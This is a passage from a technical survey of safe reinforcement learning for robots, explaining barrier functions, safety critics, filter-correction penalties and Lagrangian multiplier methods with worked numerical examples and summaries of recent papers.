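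On the physical robot, with no filter running, the policy slowed down or turned aside when the operator's command would have led it into an obstacle. It also climbed indoor and outdoor stairs without seeing them, relying on its sense of its own joints and movement. It climbed steps 0.3 m high, on which a policy without the CBF-RL changes caught its foot and stumbled. The barrier may not fully explain that difference, because the stair reward also adjusted the target foot height and penalised force on the swinging foot. The paper presents these runs as demonstrations and gives no success rate for the hardware.

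### Critics that predict failure

Writing down h requires someone to know in advance what is dangerous and how the robot moves. A safety critic is a network that learns to predict danger from experience, much as the value function learns to predict return.

In *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024), the critic takes a state and an action and outputs Q, a discounted probability of failure between 0 and 1. If failure is certain in five steps and the critic's discount factor is 0.9, Q should be 0.59. The program then changes the reward r according to its sign:

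r′ = (1 − kQ) × r if r is zero or positive

r′ = kQ × r if r is negative

The factor k sets how strongly the critic affects the reward. For example, passing close to the vase might earn 2 points with a Q of 0.6, while swinging wide earns 1 point with a Q of 0.1. With k = 1, the adjusted rewards are 0.8 and 0.9, so the detour scores higher. An actual failure still receives a large fixed penalty, which the program sets using the formula from Thomas and colleagues.

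When Q is zero, the rule for negative rewards sets them all to zero. As a side effect, a safe action that wastes a lot of energy scores the same as one that wastes little. In a task that relies on penalties for time or effort, an accurate critic would remove much of the information about how to do the task well.

Honari and colleagues derive a condition under which every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one. It compares the worst possible return after a safe action with the best after an unsafe one. Giving the critic more influence can break this condition. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the critic's own discount factor is close to 1, failure follows an unsafe action within 10 steps, and the failure penalty is 2 points per step from then on.

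| Critic's influence, k | Worst return after a safe action | Best return after an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −181 |
| 3 | −300 | −200 |

At k = 3 the guarantee no longer holds. It depends on the fixed penalty for failure, which a badly wrong critic can outweigh. In the worst case, the critic predicts near-certain failure in a perfectly safe state, and the formula triples every negative reward there.

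Honari and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated tasks, including speed-limited walking, circling inside a boundary, and turning an egg in a robotic hand without pressing harder than 20 newtons. They compared it with six other methods, one of which used only the fixed failure penalty. They report better returns and safety than the alternatives in two tasks, fewer failures at comparable returns in three, and higher returns with near-best safety in the other two.

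The paper presents the method as a way to avoid tuning a safety threshold, but it still tunes one setting for each task, the gap between the two returns in the table. A smaller gap allowed more risk and worked better for one walking robot but worse for another, so the designer still has to experiment.

### Critics that predict the total cost

Many tasks allow some unsafe events, up to a cost limit d. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, therefore train a critic to predict future cost instead of the probability of failure. At each step the program adds the prediction to the cost so far in the episode, which gives an estimated total x. It then multiplies the reward by

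f(x) = (1 − b^(x − d)) × b^d / (b^d − 1)

With their settings of b = 3 and d = 25, the last fraction is almost exactly 1, and the multiplier behaves as follows:

| Estimated total cost, x | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.996 |
| 24 | 0.667 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 |
| 28 | −26 |
| 30 | −242 |

The robot keeps its full reward when it is far below the limit, but just above the limit, an action that would have earned 1 point loses 2. The multiplier depends on the critic's predictions, which depend on what the policy will do next. The update also uses this dependence to directly raise the probability of next actions with a low predicted cost. When Zhang and Guo removed this part of the update, rewards grew more slowly and varied more between runs.

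Because the curve is steep, prediction errors near the limit can change the multiplier sharply. A prediction that is two units too high can change it from 0.667 to −2. The program caps the critic's prediction at 25 but then adds the cost already incurred. If the robot has incurred a cost of 10 and the critic wrongly predicts 25 more, the multiplier is −59,048.

Zhang and Guo start with a limit of 50 and lower it steadily to 25 over the first 50 rounds, because the critic is least accurate early in training. Without this schedule, the Point robot earned much less reward on the harder goal task.

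A second problem is that the formula works as intended only when rewards are positive. In Safety Gym's goal task, the robot gets positive reward for moving toward the goal and negative reward for moving away, so a negative multiplier rewards it for retreating, even if a hazard lies behind the robot.

The critic also accounts for less of the future cost than the formula suggests, because it discounts future costs while the cost so far counts in full. Suppose a robot incurs a steady cost of 0.1 per step in an episode of 1,000 steps. Its total will be 100, four times the limit of 25. An exact critic with a discount factor of 0.99 predicts a future cost of about 10, so the estimated total passes the limit after 150 steps. Without a critic, the total would pass it after 250 steps.

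Most of this head start may disappear in practice. The critic's training loss includes 0.1 times the square of its prediction, to prevent exaggerated predictions. In the steady example, a critic that minimises this loss against a fixed target at each update settles at about 0.9 instead of 10, and the estimated total passes 25 only 9 steps early. Real costs come in bursts and neural networks don't converge this exactly, but the penalty biases the critic toward underestimating danger.

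On six Safety Gym tasks with three runs each, the method kept the average cost close to the limit of 25. It earned more reward than the two comparison methods that also kept cost roughly within the limit, one of which was PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Plain PPO and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the constraint into each update, sometimes earned more, but at costs far above the limit. These results support the method as a whole but don't show how much of the benefit comes from predicting cost and how much from counting it.

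### Charging for a filter's corrections

A safety filter already produces an early warning, because every correction marks an action that would have been unsafe. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, subtract a charge from the reward:

r′ = r − w × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

Without a penalty for unsafe proposals, the policy may come to rely on the filter. Suppose the filter limits the robot's approach to 1 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 1, 1.2, 2 or 3 m/s, the robot moves at 1 m/s and earns the same reward. The four proposals therefore have the same advantage, and the update does not favour the safe one. When the designer removes the filter, the robot moves at whatever speed the policy proposes.

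*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this loss of information "action aliasing" and finds that it does more harm when the filter is part of the policy network than when it is part of the environment. Aliasing probably explains the 38.7% in the CBF-RL experiment. During training, the policy never experienced the results of its unsafe proposals, and once the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy with no safety training.

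A fixed penalty for every correction makes the three fast proposals score worse than 1 m/s, but it still penalises 3 m/s and 1.2 m/s equally. With the squared penalty and w = 1, the 3 m/s proposal loses 4 points and the 1.2 m/s proposal loses 0.04, so even a small move toward the safe speed improves the score. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared penalty.

In theory, any positive charge is enough if the filter is active during training. Because the filter replaces unsafe proposals, the policy gains nothing by making one and can always do better by proposing the replacement. In practice, the size of the charge matters because the policy chooses partly at random during training. Suppose proposed speeds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and each metre per second of actual speed earns 1 point. Lowering the average proposal from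 1.0 to 0.8 m/s loses about 0.14 points of task reward. It saves 0.017 points in charges if w = 1 and 1.7 points if w = 100.

With the small penalty, the best average proposed speed is about 1.11 m/s, which is above the filter's limit, and the filter corrects about 70% of proposals. With the large penalty, the best average is about 0.68 m/s and the filter corrects only about 6% of proposals, but the robot moves more slowly. Which penalty is better depends on whether the filter will still be in place later.

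Training a policy with a filter can help even if the filter will stay in place after training. A policy that has never encountered the filter may keep attempting actions that the filter stops, which makes the robot move in jerks. On a small Crazyflie drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a finished PPO policy tracked the planned path poorly when they added a filter. A policy trained with the filter and a penalty of w = 1 flew more smoothly and followed the path more closely.

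### When no charge is needed

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a policy needs no penalty if its safety filter is perfect and stays on. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action would take the robot out of the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure is still avoidable.

Such a filter leaves any safe policy unchanged, so the best policy with the filter earns at least as much as the best safe policy. It can't earn more, because the filtered result is safe whatever the policy proposes. The two returns are therefore equal, and the policy can go on proposing dangerous actions without affecting the outcome.

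The CBF-RL figures fit this result, even though its filter isn't perfect in this sense. With the filter on, training with the barrier penalty gave 99.0%, and training without it gave 98.8%. The penalty made a large difference only after the filter was removed.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, over five runs for each of two tasks. The first simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. There were no violations in training with this filter. The second used a learned estimate of which states were safe. Errors in that estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or ordinary training that ended the episode at each violation. Returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of both baselines.

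A designer who can keep a reliable filter running therefore has little need for a penalty, except to reduce jerky motion. The case for a penalty is stronger on a robot like the G1, where noisy sensors and limited computing power make a permanent filter hard to run.

### When the model or critic is wrong

A barrier function, a critic and a filter all replace the real cost with a prediction, and the policy learns from that prediction. If a critic misses a hazard, the robot runs into it, and the recorded cost gradually corrects the critic. If the critic wrongly predicts danger at a safe doorway, the policy stops using the doorway, so the program collects no more data there to correct the mistake. A hand-written barrier function doesn't learn from either kind of error.

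Penalising corrections also trains the filter's mistakes into the policy. If a filter blocks safe actions, an engineer can loosen it later, but a policy that has learned to avoid corrections will keep avoiding those actions until someone retrains it. If the filter misses a hazard, it makes no correction, so the policy receives no penalty. The designer therefore needs to keep a penalty for the unsafe event itself alongside the early signal.

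A good model can become inaccurate when friction or weight changes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a filter that uses recent movements to estimate how the robot currently responds. The filter predicts the result of several candidate actions and subtracts a safety margin that grows when recent predictions have been poor. If no candidate passes, the filter picks the one with the best score.

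The training objective adds a penalty based on a cost critic instead of penalising corrections. The penalty for an action depends on the share of the state's predicted cost that comes from it and similar actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses them. In the vase example, passing close leads to a cost of 3 and swinging wide to a cost of 1. If the policy does each half the time, passing close accounts for 75% of the predicted cost and swinging wide for 25%, so passing close receives the larger penalty.

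Once the policy passes close only 10% of the time, the shares reverse. Swinging wide now accounts for 75% of the average cost (0.9 of 1.2), so it receives the larger penalty even though the critic's predictions are exactly right. On its own, this term would push the policy back toward passing close 25% of the time. The problem disappears if the safer action has no cost, and Kwon and colleagues prove that the term doesn't affect the choice among policies with no violations. They also add the term to an algorithm that already penalises cost, and that penalty would counteract the reversal.

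In simulated tasks with friction, mass and gravity outside the training range, combining this term with the filter balanced return and safety better than six other methods did, even though those methods received the true physical values. The filter's full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task.

The formal bound is looser than these results. The paper sets the accepted rate of prediction failures at 2%, so even if a safe action is always available, the bound allows unsafe events on 2% of steps, or 20 in a 1,000-step episode. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence if the model's training data covers extreme conditions poorly, and recommend using the filter as one of several layers of protection.

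## Multipliers that set the penalty automatically

Lagrangian methods replace the designer's guess at a penalty weight with a multiplier. The training program raises the multiplier while the robot's cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below it.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The Lagrangian combines the expected return and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

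The Lagrange multiplier λ can't be negative. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the cost is below the limit, any positive λ would raise L, so the opponent picks 0 and L equals the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return, which is the solution of the CMDP.

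Training first improves the policy with λ held fixed, then changes λ with the policy held fixed. While λ is fixed, λd is constant, so the policy only has to maximise J_R − λJ_C, as it would with a fixed penalty weight.

For a given policy, the opponent's best λ is always an extreme, either 0 or the largest value allowed. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang". They avoid it with a different objective, whose best multiplier they find by a numerical search, and report that their method met the cost limit in all six settings they tested. Most methods keep the Lagrangian and move λ a small step at a time:

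θ ← θ + α × gradient of (J_R − λJ_C)

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

Here θ stands for the policy network's parameters, and α and η are step sizes. PPO-Lagrangian applies these updates to PPO. It estimates J_C from the latest batch of episodes and weights the cost advantage by λ, so in the vase example the preference reverses when λ passes 2.

A large λ would also make the policy update very large. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 2, reward then has a weight of one third and cost a weight of two thirds. The paper also uses separate value networks for reward and cost, because a single network that predicts reward minus λ times cost would be out of date whenever λ changed.

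The methods above use one λ for the whole task. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes this approach for pooling the risk of all states, and uses a network to give each state its own multiplier.

### What the multiplier measures

In the worked example, the best policy for a given λ has a cost of 50 − 12.5λ, so a limit of 25 requires λ = 2. That value equals the slope of the return curve at the limit. At the optimum, λ is therefore the return gained per extra unit of allowed cost.

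This makes the final value of λ useful to the designer. In a speed-limited task, a value of 2 means allowing one more step per episode above the speed limit would add about 2 points of reward. A value of 0 means the cost limit makes no difference, for example because it is 60 and the best policy would have a cost of 50 anyway. If λ keeps climbing throughout training, the cost is staying above its limit, and the training algorithm may be unable to find a policy that meets it.

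Unlike a fixed weight, the multiplier also adapts to the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubled, λ would rise from 2 to 4, which would bring the cost back to 25.

### Overshoot and delay

Suppose λ starts at 0 in the worked example and the policy adapts fully after each change. The initial cost is 50, which is 25 over the limit. With a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, and the next policy has a cost of 50 − 12.5 × 1.25 = 34.4. Other step sizes give very different results:

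| Step size η | Initial cost | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 45.6 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 34.4 | 28.5 | 26.3 |
| 0.08 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.15 | 50 | 3.1 | 44.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Each extra unit of λ lowers the cost by 12.5, so an update with step size η multiplies the remaining excess by 1 − 12.5η. At a step size of 0.08 this factor is zero, and a single update removes the excess. Larger steps overshoot. At 0.15 the swings slowly shrink, but at 0.2 λ jumps between 0 and 5 forever, and the robot alternates between acting recklessly and standing still. The ideal step size depends on the curve that links return to cost, which a designer doesn't know.

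Overshoot happens here even though the policy responds instantly. A policy that adapts slowly causes a different problem, because λ keeps growing while the policy catches up. Suppose each update moves the cost only a tenth of the way toward its best value for the current λ. The step size of 0.05, which worked well before, now causes large swings. The cost first falls below 25 after eight updates, when λ has reached 5.7, nearly three times its correct value. While λ comes back down, the cost sinks to 12.5. By then the robot is far too cautious, so λ falls to about 0.3 and the cost climbs to 31.5.

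Stooke and colleagues observed overshoot or slow oscillations in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. In their example, the multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The same lag appears in the slow policy above, where λ peaks just as the cost crosses the limit.

Changing λ very slowly removes the oscillation but not the violations. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies can exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect. In the worked example, a step size of 0.005 takes 50 updates to bring the cost within 1 unit of the limit, even when the policy adapts fully each time.

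### PID control of the multiplier

The standard update makes λ proportional to the running total of past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control. Thermostats and cruise controls often add terms for the current error and its rate of change, which gives proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Stooke and colleagues applied the same idea to λ in 2020:

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

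Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. I is the running total of the excesses, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. Each constant K sets the strength of one term. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary rule.

The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost is too high and withdraws it as the cost comes down. Adding it to the slow policy in the worked example, with K_P = 0.2 and K_I = 0.05, damps the swings:

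| | Integral term only | Integral and proportional terms |
|---|---|---|
| Updates until the cost is below 25 | 8 | 7 |
| Lowest cost after that | 12.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest cost on the rebound | 31.5 | 25.1 |

The cost falls hardly any sooner, because the policy can change only so fast. Most of the benefit comes afterwards, when the proportional term turns negative and cancels part of the accumulated penalty.

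The derivative term can act before the cost reaches the limit. If the cost rises from 15 to 20 in one update, a K_D of 0.1 adds 0.5 to λ even though 20 is still permitted. In a test with the four-legged robot Doggo, this term removed the overshoot and slowed the rise in cost toward the limit. Because cost estimates are noisy, Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms. Ji and colleagues warn that too large a derivative gain makes the multiplier react to noise.

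Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term in four Safety Gym environments, with four runs per setting. Total violations over training were lower with the term across a wide range of integral gains. On the harder Doggo goal task, the term also gave combinations of high return and few violations that the ordinary rule didn't reach at any setting.

A simpler remedy would be to raise K_I so that λ responds faster. In these experiments, this reduced the cost oscillations and eventually removed them, but returns fell because λ swung between extremes even when the cost curve was steady. The policy was therefore often learning almost entirely from reward or almost entirely from cost. This may also explain why Ji and colleagues associate a high learning rate for λ with excessive oscillation.

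### Correcting for the scale of reward and cost

A multiplier eventually adapts to the scale of the rewards, but its step size doesn't. If every reward in the worked example were a tenth as large, the correct λ would be 0.2, but the first update at a step size of 0.05 would still raise λ to 1.25. That would stop the robot completely, and the cost would then alternate between 50 and 0.

Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost part of the policy update by

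‖gradient of J_R‖ / ‖gradient of J_C‖

The double bars denote the length of the gradient, which measures how strongly the objective responds to changes in the policy's parameters. After the correction, reward and cost influence the policy equally when λ = 1. In the worked example, the ratio at the limit is 2, the same as the ordinary multiplier, so the corrected multiplier is 1. If the rewards are ten times smaller, the ratio falls to 0.2, but the corrected multiplier is still 1.

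A test of the correction multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10 on the easier goal task with the Point robot. The three runs learned very differently without the correction, but their cost, return and multiplier curves were nearly identical with it. The designer still has to choose the PID constants, but the same constants are more likely to work on another task.

### A moving target for the cost

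Early in training, the cost may be far above the limit, and a rule that tries to close the gap at once makes λ jump. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace the limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to d. If the cost starts at a steady 50, the target after t updates is

r(t) = 25 + 25 × (1 + kt) × e^(−kt)

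The constant k sets how quickly the target falls. At k = 0.1 the target is 43.4 after 10 updates, 35.2 after 20 and 26.0 after 50. A cost of 40 after 10 updates is therefore below the target but well above the limit. The schedule permits early violations by design so that the cost approaches the limit more smoothly, which is reasonable in a simulator but questionable on a physical robot.

The other part of the method comes from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering technique that treats everything pushing a system off course as one disturbance. A small running calculation called the observer estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the controller counteracts it. In training, the disturbance would include noise in the cost estimates and the policy's drift toward riskier behaviour.

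If e is the gap between the cost and the moving target, the multiplier works out as

λ = (a + ωb) × e + ωa × (accumulated e) + (b + ω) × (rate of change of e) − (acceleration of the target)

Here a and b are control gains and ω is the speed of the observer. The first three terms are a PID rule. When the target is constant, the last term vanishes and the method reduces to PID control with gains calculated from a, b and ω. The moving target is therefore the main structural difference from PID control, while the observer provides another way to choose the gains.

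Zhang and colleagues derive a minimum value of ω that guarantees stability, and say it removes the trial and error of PID tuning. However, the formula needs upper bounds on how strongly the disturbance depends on the cost and how fast it changes. Nobody knows these bounds for a neural network in training, so the designer still has to estimate them or choose a large ω.

On benchmarks from OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, the paper reports up to 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower average cost, with competitive rewards. These are the largest reductions, so they don't indicate what to expect on a typical task.

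### Penalties that grow with the violation

An augmented Lagrangian puts the quick reaction into the policy's objective instead of the rule for λ. In *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the policy maximises

J_R − λ × (J_C − d) − (β/2) × max(0, J_C − d)²

The squared term raises the weight on cost from λ to λ + β × (J_C − d) when the cost J_C is over the limit d. If λ is 1, β is 0.1 and the cost is 15 over the limit, the weight immediately becomes 2.5. The extra 1.5 fades as the cost returns to the limit, so λ doesn't have to rise and fall as far.

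The squared term can't replace λ. Without a multiplier, the best policy in the worked example exceeds the limit by 2/(0.08 + β), which is 1.85 at β = 1 and 0.20 at β = 10. The excess never reaches zero because the squared term's slope is zero at the limit, where a weight of 2 is needed to keep the policy from exceeding it. A huge β would make the excess negligible but the optimisation numerically unstable.

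Ding and colleagues claim that with λ included, a finite β makes the method exact. Their theorem states that once β is large enough and λ is close to its optimal value, any feasible policy where the objective's gradient is zero satisfies the optimality conditions of the constrained problem. The worked example contradicts this. At λ = 2.1, the best policy has a cost of 23.75 for any β, because the squared term is zero below the limit. This policy is feasible, but its return is 72.4 instead of 75. The method is exact in this example only when λ = 2, so it still relies on the update to lower λ when the cost is below the limit.

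That update has an extra term, which the paper calls momentum:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d) + k × (J_C − previous J_C))

Over many updates, the changes in cost add up to the current cost minus the initial cost. As long as λ stays above zero, the extra term therefore contributes a constant plus k times the current cost. Although the term contains a rate of change, it works like the proportional term in PID control.

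Ding and colleagues tested PPO-EAL in simulation on balancing a pole and a double pendulum, reaching with a seven-jointed arm, and four-legged walking. They report that it earned higher rewards than comparable methods and kept costs closer to the limits. They also transferred a gear-assembly policy to a physical robot without further training, and report more successes and lower peak contact forces.

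*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* also uses an augmented Lagrangian, which guides each denoising step in policies that produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The paper attributes unstable training to the several peaks and valleys of the ordinary Lagrangian.

### Dividing by the steepness of the constraint

CSPO, the algorithm by Belouadah and colleagues whose clipping was described earlier, also addresses the delay in λ. A constant β ignores the fact that a small change in the policy network's parameters alters the cost sharply in some regions and barely at all in others.

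Let g be the excess cost, J_C − d, and ∇g its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. If the cost changed in a straight line, the shortest step back to the limit would be

−(g / ‖∇g‖²) × ∇g

with a length of g/‖∇g‖. Belouadah and colleagues build this step into the objective, which makes the effective multiplier

λ + α × max(0, g) / (‖∇g‖² + ε)

In this formula α is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For an excess of 10, with α = 1 and ε negligible, the correction works out as follows:

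| | Flat region | Steep region |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the cost gradient | 5 | 20 |
| Addition to the multiplier | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Length of the corrective step | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predicted fall in cost | 10 | 10 |

An ordinary multiplier does the reverse. It pushes the parameters with a strength of λ times the length of the gradient, so the push is four times as strong in the steep region, where a small step would be enough. Each unit of step also lowers the predicted cost four times as much there, so the total predicted fall is sixteen times as large, and the policy can easily overshoot.

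The correction is zero for any feasible policy, so it doesn't change which policies satisfy the optimality conditions of the constrained problem. In the worked example, λ must still reach 2 for the policy to settle at a cost of 25.

Where the cost is very flat, the formula can give too large a step. If the gradient's length is 0.1, the formula adds 1,000 to the multiplier and gives a step of length 100, far beyond the range in which a straight line describes the cost well. Noise in the gradient could have a similar effect. Belouadah and colleagues therefore cap the correction factor and average it over recent updates. The optimiser's learning rate further reduces each step, so the policy takes several steps to return to the cost limit. In their navigation and locomotion experiments, CSPO recovered from violations faster than other multiplier and penalty methods and kept more of its reward.

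### How sensitive training is to the multiplier

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic updates find a good weight. They used the Point robot on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks: driving in a circle, reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed weights, ten runs per weight, and plotted return and cost against the weight. They compared the results at the weight that gave a cost of 25 with those of PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusted the weight λ automatically.

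The best weight differed between tasks, with no pattern that would help a designer guess it. Returns fell above that weight, so only weights close to it gave both an acceptable cost and a high return. PPO-Lagrangian matched the best fixed weight in the circle and goal tasks and achieved higher returns in the button and push tasks. It did not need the 250 runs per task required to search for a fixed weight.

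An adaptive weight can beat the best fixed one, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to the order of learning. Their multiplier started at 0.001, so the robot first learned the task with almost no penalty and then became more careful, whereas a fixed weight slowed learning from the beginning. The push result is less certain because training there hadn't fully converged.

This order of learning means more violations early on. Ji and colleagues describe the same trade-off in choosing the initial value of λ, where a high value makes early exploration safer but can stop the robot from completing the task, and a low value delays safe behaviour.

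Spoor and colleagues also compared the ordinary update with PID control in longer training and averaged the results over six runs. The table shows the best return among policies within the limit and the share of time steps over the limit after the policy first reached that limit.

| Task | Ordinary update: return | Over the limit | PID: return | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
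| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | none | never reached it |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID control made λ steadier but was clearly better on only two tasks. This is weak evidence against the method, since Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, which had no derivative term. By the paper's formulas, the PID version's integral gain was also 350 times smaller than the ordinary update's step size. With an excess cost of 25, the ordinary rule raises λ by 0.875 per update and the integral term raises it by only 0.0025, which may explain why PID never met the limit in the goal task. The result supports the paper's warning that PID control needs tuning for each task.

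Even after reaching the limit, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it for between a fifth and nearly half of its training. Spoor and colleagues suggest saving policies throughout training and using the best one that meets the limit. In a simulator, the choice of policy then doesn't depend on where in the cycle training stops. The designer should measure the chosen policy's cost again on new episodes, because the measurements are noisy and some of the many saved policies will appear to meet the limit by luck.

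### When no single weight gives the right policy

Suppose a robot has only three policies to choose from, and the cost limit is 25:

| Policy | Cost | Return | Score at weight 1 | At weight 2 | At weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 25 | 40 | 15 | −10 | −35 |
| Fast | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −50 |

The careful policy is the best feasible choice, but no weight gives it the highest score. It outscores staying put only if the weight is below 1.6, and it outscores the fast policy only if the weight is above 2.4.

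The robot can do better than the careful policy by tossing a coin before each episode, using the fast policy on heads and staying put on tails. The average cost is then 25, which meets the limit, and the average return is 50, which is 10 points more than the careful policy earns.

The Lagrangian gives the same answer. For each λ, we add the constant 25λ back to the best score in the table. The result is 100 − 25λ below λ = 2 and 25λ above it, with a minimum of 50 at λ = 2. This minimum is 10 more than the return of the best single feasible policy, a difference called the duality gap. If mixtures are allowed, the best feasible return is also 50, so the gap disappears.

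Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided some policy stays strictly below the limit. This is why adjusting λ can, in principle, solve the constrained problem exactly. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related fact. If a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, its return and cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies. A single policy that randomises its actions can then produce the same average return and cost as a mixture of two policies.

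A zero duality gap guarantees the right value, but the updates may still not settle on the right policy. In the three-policy example, λ rises while the robot uses the fast policy. Once λ passes 2, the robot stays put and λ falls again. A smaller step size shrinks the swings in λ, but the cost still jumps between 50 and 0. Over many updates the policies average a cost of 25 and a return of 50, but the policy in use when training stops either has twice the allowed cost or does nothing useful.

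Lu and colleagues point out that many convergence guarantees apply only to a policy chosen at random from all those produced during training. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, and any one of them may seriously violate the limit. Engineers usually keep the last policy, which these guarantees don't cover.

Real tasks may come close to this situation. Spoor and colleagues found that return rose almost linearly with the allowed cost in their four navigation tasks. If the line were perfectly straight, raising the weight slightly could switch the selected policy from the riskiest to the safest. A nearly straight line would therefore help explain why their results were so sensitive to the weight.

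Lu and colleagues solve the problem with a different augmented Lagrangian. Its squared term starts to act before the cost reaches the limit, and the effective weight on cost is

max(0, λ + β × (J_C − d))

This weight falls when the cost is below the limit and rises when it is above, so the objective no longer gives all mixtures the same value. Suppose the robot can mix the fast policy and staying put in any proportion, β is 1 and λ starts at 0. The best mixture at first has a cost of 27. Each update raises λ by half of β times the excess, which halves the excess, so the cost falls to 26, then 25.5, and approaches the limit of 25. The final policy is therefore itself close to the right mixture.

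The proof covers tasks whose states and actions can be listed in a table, and a simple class of parameterised policies. Its upper bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows with the inverse sixth power of the permitted error, so halving that error could take 64 times as many evaluations. The evidence for neural networks is experimental. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

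In their work on state-augmented constrained learning, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the current λ as an additional input and keep updating λ while the robot is in use. In the three-policy example, the robot would drive fast until its accumulated cost pushed λ above 2, then stay put until λ fell again. This alternation, which prevents ordinary training from settling, is intended here, and it makes the long-run average cost approach the limit. However, the robot must be able to measure its own cost during operation, and about half of its episodes would still have a cost of 50.

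## Penalty functions that also reward a safety margin

A multiplier changes over many updates, so its value depends on the history of training. A penalty function depends only on the current gap between expected cost and the limit:

x = J_C − d

The gap, x, is positive when the policy is over the limit and negative when it is under it. The program calculates a penalty from x and adds it to the policy's loss, the quantity that training minimises.

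The update depends on the penalty function's slope. If one more unit of cost raises the penalty by 3, the update is the same as it would be with a fixed penalty weight of 3. A penalty function therefore gives a different weight at each value of x. In the worked example, return rises by 2 points per unit of cost at the limit of 25, so training stops adding cost roughly where the penalty's slope reaches 2. If the slope reaches 2 before x reaches zero, the policy keeps a safety margin.

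### A barrier that rises before the limit

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, borrowed the logarithmic barrier from interior-point methods, a standard family of optimisation techniques. Their algorithm, interior-point policy optimisation, maximises

PPO's clipped objective + (1/t) × log(−x)

The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as x, the cost minus the limit, approaches zero from below, so no finite gain in reward can offset reaching the limit. The weight on cost is 1/(t × |x|), which grows as the cost nears the limit. With t = 1, the weight is 0.1 when the cost is 10 units below the limit, 1 at one unit below and 10 at a tenth of a unit below.

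The constant t sets how closely the policy may approach the limit. In the worked example it has this effect:

| t | Cost of the best policy | Its return | Return lost to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.73 | 65.73 | 9.27 |
| 1 | 24.51 | 74.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 24.95 | 74.90 | 0.10 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 1/t for each constraint, provided the best policy is strictly inside the limits. The example comes close to all of its bounds, which are 10, 1 and 0.1, because the weight multiplied by the margin always equals 1/t, so a policy that stops where the weight is about 2 must have a margin of about 1/(2t).

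Belouadah and colleagues point out that a large t, despite its appeal, makes gradients near the limit steeper. At t = 1, the weight rises from 1 to 4 as the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.25. At t = 10, the same rise happens as the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.025, and a single noisy update can cross that whole range. Beyond the limit, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, so it can't guide the policy back.

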